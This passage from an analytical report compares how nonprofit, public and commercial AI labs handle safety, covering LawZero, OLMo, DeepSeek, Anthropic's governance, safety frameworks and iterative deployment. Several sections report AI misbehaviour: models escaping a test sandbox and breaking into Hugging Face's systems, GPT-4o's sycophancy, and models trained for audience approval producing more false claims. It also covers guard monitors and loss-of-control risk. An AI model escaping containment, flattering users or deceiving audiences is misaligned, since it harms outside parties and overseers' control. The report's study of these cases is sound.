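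Investor pressure has not yet led to a product, and with that much money in the bank, Sutskever can probably resist it for some time. But he has softened the plan himself. In late 2025, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that even a company heading straight for superintelligence would release it gradually, and that the system would keep learning once people were using it. He also said the company might release something sooner if superintelligence turned out to be far off. In saying this, he concedes part of the argument for iterative deployment, even though he has more reason than most to reject it.

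Other new laboratories have been quicker to seek customers. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion and has already launched a service for customising models, as Singh notes.

Safe Superintelligence has not yet shown that research without sales is safer. Outsiders cannot test anything it has built, whereas anyone who pays for a subscription can test OpenAI's models for faults.

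### A nonprofit with two governments behind it

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 because he thought competition was making companies and countries accelerate without enough caution (*Introducing LawZero*). It started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

LawZero wants to build Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but doesn't act. Most AI companies are building agents, which pursue goals for their users. Bengio fears that agents could develop their own goals. He told Fortune (2026) that the commercial pressure to automate work is "irresistible".

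Scientist AI centres on a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given everything in its training data. The researchers attach context to the statements it learns from. If a website contains the claim that a medicine is safe, the predictor should learn that the claim appears there and separately estimate how likely it is to be true. Bengio and his colleagues have published a formal argument that such a predictor could honestly forecast what agents will do without becoming an agent itself.

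The first practical use would be as a guard for other companies' agents. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the chance of harm and blocks the action if that chance is above a set limit. The limit is difficult to set because small risks add up. If it is 0.1% and an agent takes 1,000 actions, each just under it, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), assuming the risks are independent. A guard would therefore have to track the risk of long sequences of actions as well as single ones. A user could also ask an honest predictor which plan is most likely to succeed, then carry it out even if it is harmful. Bengio accepts that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and one purpose of LawZero's prominent board is to guard against this.

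By early 2026 LawZero was looking for more money. The Logic reported that it had won a grant from the Gates Foundation and that Canada had signed a letter of intent to support it. On September 16, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million, with C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. This is a large grant for a safety laboratory and equals about two days of Anthropic's compute bill. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated compute in Canada, according to LawZero (2026).

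LawZero chose to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures", as quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. It now depends heavily on the Canadian and German governments, whose ministers gave national reasons for funding it. Canada's AI minister spoke of building AI "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart spoke of technological sovereignty. Neither aim conflicts with safety at present, but either might if LawZero decided that its best system was too dangerous to release, or that it should share a safety method with laboratories in rival countries.

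Nvidia is a donor as well. It also gave $77 million towards a $152 million programme that the Allen Institute for AI leads, so it supports three of the laboratories that are supposed to offer an alternative to the AI industry. Nvidia gains from almost any new laboratory that needs chips, so it is a fairly undemanding donor, but it has no obvious interest in slower development.

### Models that anyone can take apart

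The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, publishes much more than most developers that call their models open. For its OLMo models, it releases the weights, the training data, the code and copies of the model saved at many points during training, so outsiders can check where an ability or a fault came from. The institute's five-year, $152 million programme, announced in August 2025, receives $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia.

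The institute released OLMo 3 in November 2025. Training the larger, 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, that comes to about $2.75 million, less than 1% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

EleutherAI had even fewer resources. It began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, and became a nonprofit in 2023. Google and the cloud company CoreWeave gave it computing time for its early models. It has since mostly stopped trying to match the largest models and now concentrates on studying how models learn, and smaller models work well for that research.

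Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of the data was not in English. They also removed pages from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to crawl them, even when the pages had been collected before the request. A company could do the same, but it would give up data that its competitors use.

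### DeepSeek and its patron

DeepSeek comes closest to being a research laboratory that has competed with the leading companies. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The fund had bought about 10,000 advanced chips for its own work before American export controls cut off supplies. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for DeepSeek, but that the ban on chips was a problem.

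DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which works through problems step by step before it answers, in January 2025. It published the weights of both, along with detailed papers on its methods. R1's paper was especially useful to other laboratories because OpenAI had shown that this kind of reasoning worked but had kept its method secret.

However, DeepSeek doesn't publish its training data, and it sells access to its models, though cheaply. It also depends on business, since its funding came from High-Flyer's share trading. Its early freedom depended on one rich owner who didn't need a quick return. That arrangement suits research well, but it gives the public no more control than an ordinary company does. The Chinese government could also order DeepSeek to stop publishing its models if it came to see them as strategic assets.

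### How open projects divide the work

For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The projects included volunteer groups, research institutes, start-ups and large technology companies. The developers' reasons for taking part included making AI more widely available, supporting open science, serving neglected languages and building up a region's industry.

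A small group tends to do the early work on an open project. Pre-training needs expensive chips and specialised skills, so projects select their contributors carefully at that stage. Many more people join after the release, when they can adapt the model, test it or report faults. People also collaborate on data, software, evaluation, computing power and running the community. Most projects had fairly formal rules, though the body in control ranged from a single company to a loose grassroots network.

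A few groups have opened the early stage too. BigScience, which the company Hugging Face coordinated, brought together more than 1,000 contributors from 250 organisations to build the model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Marin, a newer project, does its research in public from the first day, and outsiders can propose and review changes as they would in open-source software.

BLOOM, released in 2022, was larger than GPT-3 but generally less capable than the best company models of its time. A thousand part-time contributors evidently cannot replace a full-time team that has already trained several models. Konwinski's research commons would therefore need a permanent staff to run large experiments, however many outsiders used the results.

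Open projects also struggle to keep users. Linåker and colleagues cite earlier research which found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, accounted for 99% of downloads. Users gathered around each new release and soon moved on. So a nonprofit whose model is a year behind loses most of the people who might have helped improve it. Companies have the further advantage that they can treat a free model as an investment. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta gave Llama away partly because more users would make it better.

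### The distance from the frontier

On December 3, 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind.

Both came from companies, so on Raschka's measure any nonprofit that publishes its weights must have been at least about six months behind if it was American, and at least about three months behind if it was based elsewhere.

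The actual gap is probably much wider. OLMo 3 was among the strongest fully open models when it appeared. It solved about three-quarters of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, which is roughly the score OpenAI had announced for its o1 model 14 months earlier. Fourteen months may understate OLMo 3's overall lag, because mathematics is one of the easier subjects to catch up in. Answers are simple to check, so a developer can automatically reward a model for correct ones. Apertus was further behind, roughly comparable to the Llama 3 models that Meta had released in 2024.

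Safe Superintelligence can't be ranked against other laboratories because its models are secret. They might be ahead of everyone else's or years behind. FutureSearch guesses that the company won't have a frontier-class model until about 2031.

### Is the problem money?

Money explains a lot, but less than one would expect from the budgets. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or part of a word). Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, therefore needed about 6.3 trillion trillion operations.

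| Model | Released | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Operations (trillion trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Not published | Not published | About 500, on Epoch AI's estimate |

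Apertus took almost twice as much computation to train as DeepSeek V3 and came out nine months later, but V3 was clearly more capable. A lack of chips for the final run can't explain why the Swiss team fell behind. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it can store far more knowledge without more computation per token. Apertus uses all its parameters for every token, which is simpler and easier to get right. DeepSeek also had more experience and had run more experiments, which the cost of the final run doesn't include.

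Grok 4's developer used about 80 times as much computation as the Swiss team and more than 400 times as much as the Allen Institute. A small laboratory is unlikely to make up for that difference with any improvement in method that it could keep to itself.

Talent is harder to measure, but companies can outbid any charity for it, and even a rich laboratory can lose people to them. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and, when that failed, hired the laboratory's chief executive, Daniel Gross. But DeepSeek recruited many of its staff straight from Chinese universities and trained them itself, so a laboratory can do excellent work without famous researchers if it has enough compute to train new ones.

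These laboratories trail the frontier partly by choice, which rankings of general ability don't take into account. LawZero is avoiding the autonomous agents that companies compete to build, EleutherAI chose to study small models, and the Swiss team gave up useful data to respect website owners' wishes. Judged by their own aims, these groups have done better than their position behind the frontier suggests. But their reasons for trailing make little difference to the question of who will build AGI first.

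No nonprofit or public laboratory has yet had a frontier budget, so their lag behind the frontier doesn't show that they are bad at building such models. DeepSeek's record suggests that in 2024 a patient owner with a few thousand chips could get close to the frontier. Training runs now cost far more, so the next such owner would need to be much richer.

### What the companies left undone

These laboratories have been most valuable for releasing what a company would want to keep private. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models in eight sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 copies of each saved at different points in training. Researchers can use them to find when a model memorises a passage or acquires a bias, and whether larger models do so earlier. A company could easily produce such a set, but publishing it would expose its data and methods.

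The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace lets a user select part of a model's answer and find matching passages in the training data within seconds. A match often shows whether a strange claim was copied or invented, though it doesn't prove that the model relied on that passage. People outside OpenAI and Anthropic can't do this with GPT or Claude.

EleutherAI has also tried to address the main objection to open weights, that users can remove a model's safeguards. With Britain's AI Security Institute, it filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data so that the finished models had little of that knowledge. In experiments published in August 2025, the researchers tried to restore that knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining far better than models with ordinary safeguards, and their other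 abilities did not noticeably suffer.

Anthropic published work on filtering the same month, but EleutherAI released its models, so anyone can attack them and check the result. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the conversation. EleutherAI's models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. A much more capable model might be able to work out what the filter had removed, and only a developer with a frontier budget can test this.

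## How companies with public missions have handled safety

Only companies have had the money to train frontier models so far, so they provide the evidence of how developers behave when safety costs them money. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted legal structures meant to put a public mission ahead of profit, while Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary corporation. If such structures work, OpenAI and Anthropic should have behaved differently from Google DeepMind.

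### Three structures in one market

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), written for the AI Now Institute, compares the legal forms and conduct of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all promise to benefit humanity. OpenAI has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation, so its conduct can also be compared across legal forms. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust that elects directors, and Google is a conventional for-profit company. Lévesque concluded that they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. She attributes this to the cost of AI, which keeps them dependent on investors.

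Two well-known episodes fit her conclusion. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI. In May 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort (Abiri, 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). The company announced personalised ads twenty months later.

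The comparison covers only three companies, and they compete for the same customers, investors and staff, which would push them towards similar behaviour regardless of their founding documents. It also includes no frontier developer without investors. It is good evidence that these companies' structures did not overcome market pressure, but weak evidence about what a charity would have done in their place.

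The three also behaved differently from one another. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic got the highest overall grade and led in five of six areas. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the other two companies in the top group, even though DeepMind has a conventional parent company.

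### Choices that cost money

Companies with public missions sometimes put safety ahead of revenue. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted a new contract that would let it use Anthropic's software for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. *Same Stance, Different Dance*, by mayaakim, reports that Anthropic refused the contract one day before the February 27 deadline, though it stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon instead.

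Anthropic could afford to refuse, since even a $500 million loss would have been about 3% of its revenue in the first half of the year. But refusing also made an enemy of its own government, and a company that cared only about profit would probably have signed.

Later that spring Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from general release because it could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected partners, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, access so that they could repair the flaws first. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) objects that Anthropic made all these decisions alone, without informing any regulator in advance, and that unauthorised users gained access to the model within weeks. This is a fair objection about who should decide, but the case still counts as evidence that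 Anthropic would hold back a product it could have sold.

A company doesn't need to be a public benefit corporation to show similar restraint. Meta, which has no such structure, delayed its Muse agent by several months to improve security, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

Dario Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz quotes this claim in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a real short-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances have occasionally forced its decisions. Anthropic also recovers some of the cost because its practices attract recruits. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practices had attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested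 in the same practices. He calls this a race to the top. This is a plausible way for one careful firm to improve others, but it works only as long as good recruits care about safety and have several firms to choose from.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's main structural safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a purpose trust, so its five trustees must serve a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. The Trust holds a class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets it elect directors. At first it could elect one of the five board members, and it was due to gain a second seat and then a third, giving it a majority, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. It also gets advance notice of certain major decisions.

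According to the registration statement for Anthropic's share sale, the founders jointly control a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. On Mowshowitz's reading, they can also overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The Trust would come to run Anthropic only after enough of the founders had left, and he considers it a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety.

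The Trust's role in releases was also limited. Under the safety policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to deploy a model, then share the decision with the board and the Trust before going ahead. The Trust receives the test reports and advises on changes to the policy. If it disagreed with a release, its strongest remedy would be to elect different directors later. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has a more useful power because it can halt a release.

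In *Coming Soon* (2026), a summary published ahead of her report, Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, but also to open the way to shareholder activism and stricter disclosure. The founders' share makes both effects smaller at Anthropic, because outside shareholders can't use their votes to make the company more reckless or more cautious. The market could put pressure on Anthropic only through its share price, which affects what it can pay its staff and how cheaply it can raise money.

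So the mission depends heavily on the founders' motives. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth and that the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder has less reason to cut quality if she can enjoy only part of the money saved. An Anthropic founder who honours the pledge keeps $20 of every $100. That restrains her more than most nonprofit perks would, unless she values having billions to give away, or being first to AGI, as much as having the money for herself.

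Employees are a separate difficulty. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* warns of "superstakeholders", such as scarce researchers and large technology firms, whom an AI company can't do without. In 2023, superstakeholders forced OpenAI's board to take Altman back. Anthropic gives its employees special votes mainly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most say have given up the most money. This is a sensible answer, but it hasn't yet been tested in a crisis.

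A large enough majority of investors can also dismiss the trustees. One argument for this apparent gap in the structure is that guardians can do too much as well as too little, and a board that overreaches may lose its power. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* summarises a paper on guardians whom investors can't remove. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced that the firm would stop selling through its Israeli licensee. Boycotts, lawsuits and billions in lost market value followed. Unilever then gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. The paper places OpenAI's 2023 board in the same category.

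Few benefit corporations are publicly traded, and those that are, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Companies' safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities would lead them to add safeguards or hold a model back. All three companies in Lévesque's comparison have tied some of these commitments to what their rivals do.

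Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its measures would reduce the risk to society only if other developers provided similar protection. Two months later OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm.

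Anthropic had gone further than either. In 2023 it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise to stop unilaterally. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

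The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some dangers. If criminals can already get help with an attack from a rival's unprotected model, a second such model adds little risk. The reasoning is much less convincing for loss of control. Suppose two models each have an independent 5% chance of escaping their developers' control. The chance that at least one escapes is 9.75%. In that case, a company that relaxed its precautions against loss of control because a rival had done so would nearly double the risk.

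Companies have reportedly cut testing time as well. The Financial Times (2025) reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true, since software can run thousands of tests in an afternoon, but automation would not help find an ability that nobody thought to write a test for.

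Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and gave up its pledge to stop training in the same month. The two decisions make more sense together because they put different things at risk. Refusing a contract costs a known sum, but stopping while others continue could lose a company its place at the frontier, where its leaders believe they can do most for safety. The delays of Mythos and Muse, and OpenAI's pause in September 2026, also left each company able to catch up. These companies sometimes choose safety over revenue, so Lévesque's finding does not describe every conflict, but they have not yet chosen safety over keeping up with competitors.

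### What a company learns from its customers

Supporters of iterative deployment accept much of this but argue that releasing products makes AI safer in ways that testing can't. Their best argument is that wide use exposes rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000, a laboratory that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. A million users having one conversation each would produce around ten cases.

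A company also learns from releasing a model what people want to do with it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed the group's accounts and warned the targets. It could see the campaign because the attackers were using its computers, and it published details that other companies could learn from. The developer of an open-weight model would probably not have seen the campaign. A laboratory with no customers would have had no such misuse to report, but it also would not have supplied the attackers with a tool.

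Companies also learn about safety problems from ordinary use of their products. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. No laboratory could have learned the size of this problem from its own staff. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians and retrained the model to respond better in such conversations.

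The best-documented fault of this kind is the GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025. The new version of ChatGPT's main model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and people in a small trial liked it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

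Both sides can cite this case. Public release exposed the fault quickly, and OpenAI corrected it and described its mistake in unusual detail. But the fault came partly from training the model to please its users, and the company gave customers' approval more weight than its own experts' doubts. It takes experiments, rather than a single incident, to show how far such training changes a model.

Commercial pressure helps fix faults that customers dislike. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," Zuckerberg wrote in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. A business that hands its accounts to an AI agent will pay more for one that doesn't invent figures. But customers pay for reliability towards themselves, not towards bystanders, who pay nothing. An agent that helps its user cheat a third party is still well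 aligned with that user.

Customers may pay to avoid safeguards. In its Public Benefit Report of October 2026, Anthropic concedes that its safeguards can block legitimate work by defenders and researchers, and that verification for an exemption can take days or weeks (quoted in Davis, *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*). Kreps wonders whether American companies will rethink such safeguards as they face Chinese open models that refuse fewer requests.

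If companies learn a lot from deployment, they should be publishing a lot about it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,178 safety and reliability papers, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It compares the research of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while their attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, declined. The study also found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, addictive or persuasive features, and false statements by models.

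Papers are an imperfect measure, because a company may study its users closely and keep the results to itself. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of AGI may also be glad that companies concentrate on alignment. But the argument for learning through deployment is partly that society learns from it, and only the company learns from unpublished results. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to data on how people use deployed models. This wouldn't require a change of ownership.

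### Users as test subjects

One objection to this method is that it finds faults by letting them hurt people. Drug companies also learn from patients, but they have to recruit volunteers, explain the risks, satisfy an ethics committee and begin with small groups, while ChatGPT's users only had to agree to terms of service. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility.

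Scale makes the objection stronger. In the example above, a million users would produce about ten cases of the fault, probably enough for the developer to notice it. Releasing the model to 800 million users at once would produce about 8,000 cases, and the extra cases would cause a great deal more harm while teaching the developer little more. A developer that wanted only to learn would therefore widen access gradually as results came in. Companies often start with small trials, but they also have commercial reasons to reach everyone quickly.

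The GPT-4o case shows that a small trial isn't enough by itself, because participants liked the faulty model. Someone, preferably a person who doesn't gain from the launch, also has to look for harm that users don't notice or complain about.

The Business Times opinion article *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* goes further, claiming that no other industry lets companies judge the risks of their own products and decide whether to release them. That is an exaggeration, since American makers of food supplements can sell most of their products without approval. But medicines and airliners do need approval, and they are better comparisons for a technology whose developers warn that it could cause a catastrophe.

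### An incident without a product

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability, reached the open internet and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. One of the models was not yet on sale. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to solve the test and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents during testing, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

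No customer was involved, so ending sales would not by itself have prevented the incident. A charity or national laboratory would have to run the same kind of test to find out what its models could do, and would get the same result if it contained them no better. Commercial haste may have affected how carefully OpenAI prepared the test. But under the race model, any team that strongly wants to avoid losing would be just as hasty.

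But the incident also weakens the case for iterative deployment. Gradual release protects the public only from faults that appear after release. In this case, a model that was not yet on sale harmed an outside company, so customer feedback could not have given a warning. As models become more capable, more of the danger may arise before release, when outsiders have the least information.

### Asking to slow down together

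Within about a week of the disclosure, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI development, but did not ask for a pause. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, and Meta AI's chief scientist.

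The signatories, who work at AI companies and hold shares in them, say that every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This confirms what Armstrong and colleagues had derived in theory. The signatories name countries as well as companies, so they don't treat profit as the only cause. They gave up little by signing, and they disagreed about the remedy. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that a plan was better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

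Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* criticises the statement for taking private ownership for granted. Government-backed pacing could make the leading companies indispensable, because they would help define the dangers and write the rules. The omission is real, but far fewer of these employees would have signed a statement that also demanded public ownership.

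Amodei turned the request into a plan in September. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks worse, and that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Two developments had changed his mind: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the July incident. He thought that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his steps:

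1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with other countries, including China, while keeping their lead through controls on chips.

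A company can take the first step alone, but the second runs into competition law, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products is normally what a cartel does. Amodei asked for an exemption. The head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek one while lobbying for new rules, according to Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*. This is a disadvantage of leaving AGI to competing companies, since a government that owned two laboratories could order both to slow down.

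Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call within hours. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about commercial incentives but objected that the call came from him, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and a slowdown that its leaders helped design might preserve its position. This suspicion is reasonable, and it is a reason to prefer outside evaluators and legislation to an agreement among the companies. Still, it would be odd for a company that only wanted to protect its lead to invite permanent evaluators.

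Some of Anthropic's staff are more pessimistic than its chief executive. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The next month, Anthropic's Public Benefit Report listed solving the technical problems of AI safety as the first of its five objectives.

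On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It can't compel a careless company to act, and it adds little to what careful companies already do. By November, Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had brought in what Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded" ones. Amodei published a second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for legislation and a list of Anthropic's voluntary actions.

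### Serving users instead of racing

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. In his view, each company can already take the time it needs, and has reason to, because customers avoid badly aligned agents and courts can hold a careless developer liable. A few weeks earlier, Meta had agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. A settlement that large should deter companies, but it came years after the alleged harm, and those products had served users' immediate wishes very well.

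Zuckerberg also said that committing "the significant majority of compute towards serving people" instead of racing towards self-improving AI is among the best ways to develop the technology safely, as Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports. On this view, products slow that race because chips used to answer customers' questions aren't training the next model.

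By that standard, Anthropic looks less cautious than its reputation suggests, since most of its compute goes to training, research and internal use. A laboratory like Safe Superintelligence can use all of its compute for research. People who worry most about fast self-improvement therefore have some reason to prefer companies with many users over research bodies of the same size.

Serving customers slows research less over time, because customers pay. If Anthropic moved $1 billion of compute from research to customers and earned the same return as in the first half of 2026, research would slow at first, but the company would then have almost $7 billion to spend on more chips. Serving users slows AI development in the long run only if the developer doesn't spend the proceeds on research, or if something else limits how much it may train. Meta's Muse models reached the frontier within a month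 of Zuckerberg's post, and Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that a coordinated slowdown fails if even one such company doesn't join.

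## Experiments on models tuned for sales and approval

Zuckerberg's argument that serving users is among the safest ways to develop AI depends on the assumption that a model that pleases its customers also does them good. Researchers can't tell from company records whether this is true, because a company's conduct has many causes. They can isolate one cause in an experiment by training or instructing a model to pursue a commercial goal and comparing it with a version without that goal.

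### Training a model to win buyers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They worked from real product descriptions, biographies and articles, and were told to stay truthful.

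The model wrote two pitches for each product. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different biographies, who commented on both pitches and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other. In a variant that usually worked better, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments, so it could learn which parts of a pitch had persuaded them. The elections and social media tasks worked the same way.

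El and Zou then set each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per market, and had GPT-4o check the messages against their sources. These are the results for the variant that used comments:

| Market | Model | Contests won against untrained version | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
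| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The gains are modest, since a model that had learned nothing would win half its contests. False content rose in five of the six cases. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama, and both models encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often in their posts. El and Zou tested one of the gains with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

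The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's 6.3-point gain came with a 5.7% rise in deception, and the 14% rise came with a 5.9-point gain. Even the 14% rise is only three or four more misleading pitches in 1,024, which could be chance. The social media result is harder to dismiss as chance, since Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 to 49. But Llama's fell from about 80 to 57 while it was winning more readers, so competition for readers doesn't always reward false posts.

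The models weren't penalized for false claims, because the simulated customers saw the pitches but not the facts. One trained model's pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A real buyer might notice when the case arrived, then return it or write a bad review. The experiment is therefore a better guide to sales of goods whose quality buyers can't check, the kind Hansmann wrote about, than to ordinary shopping.

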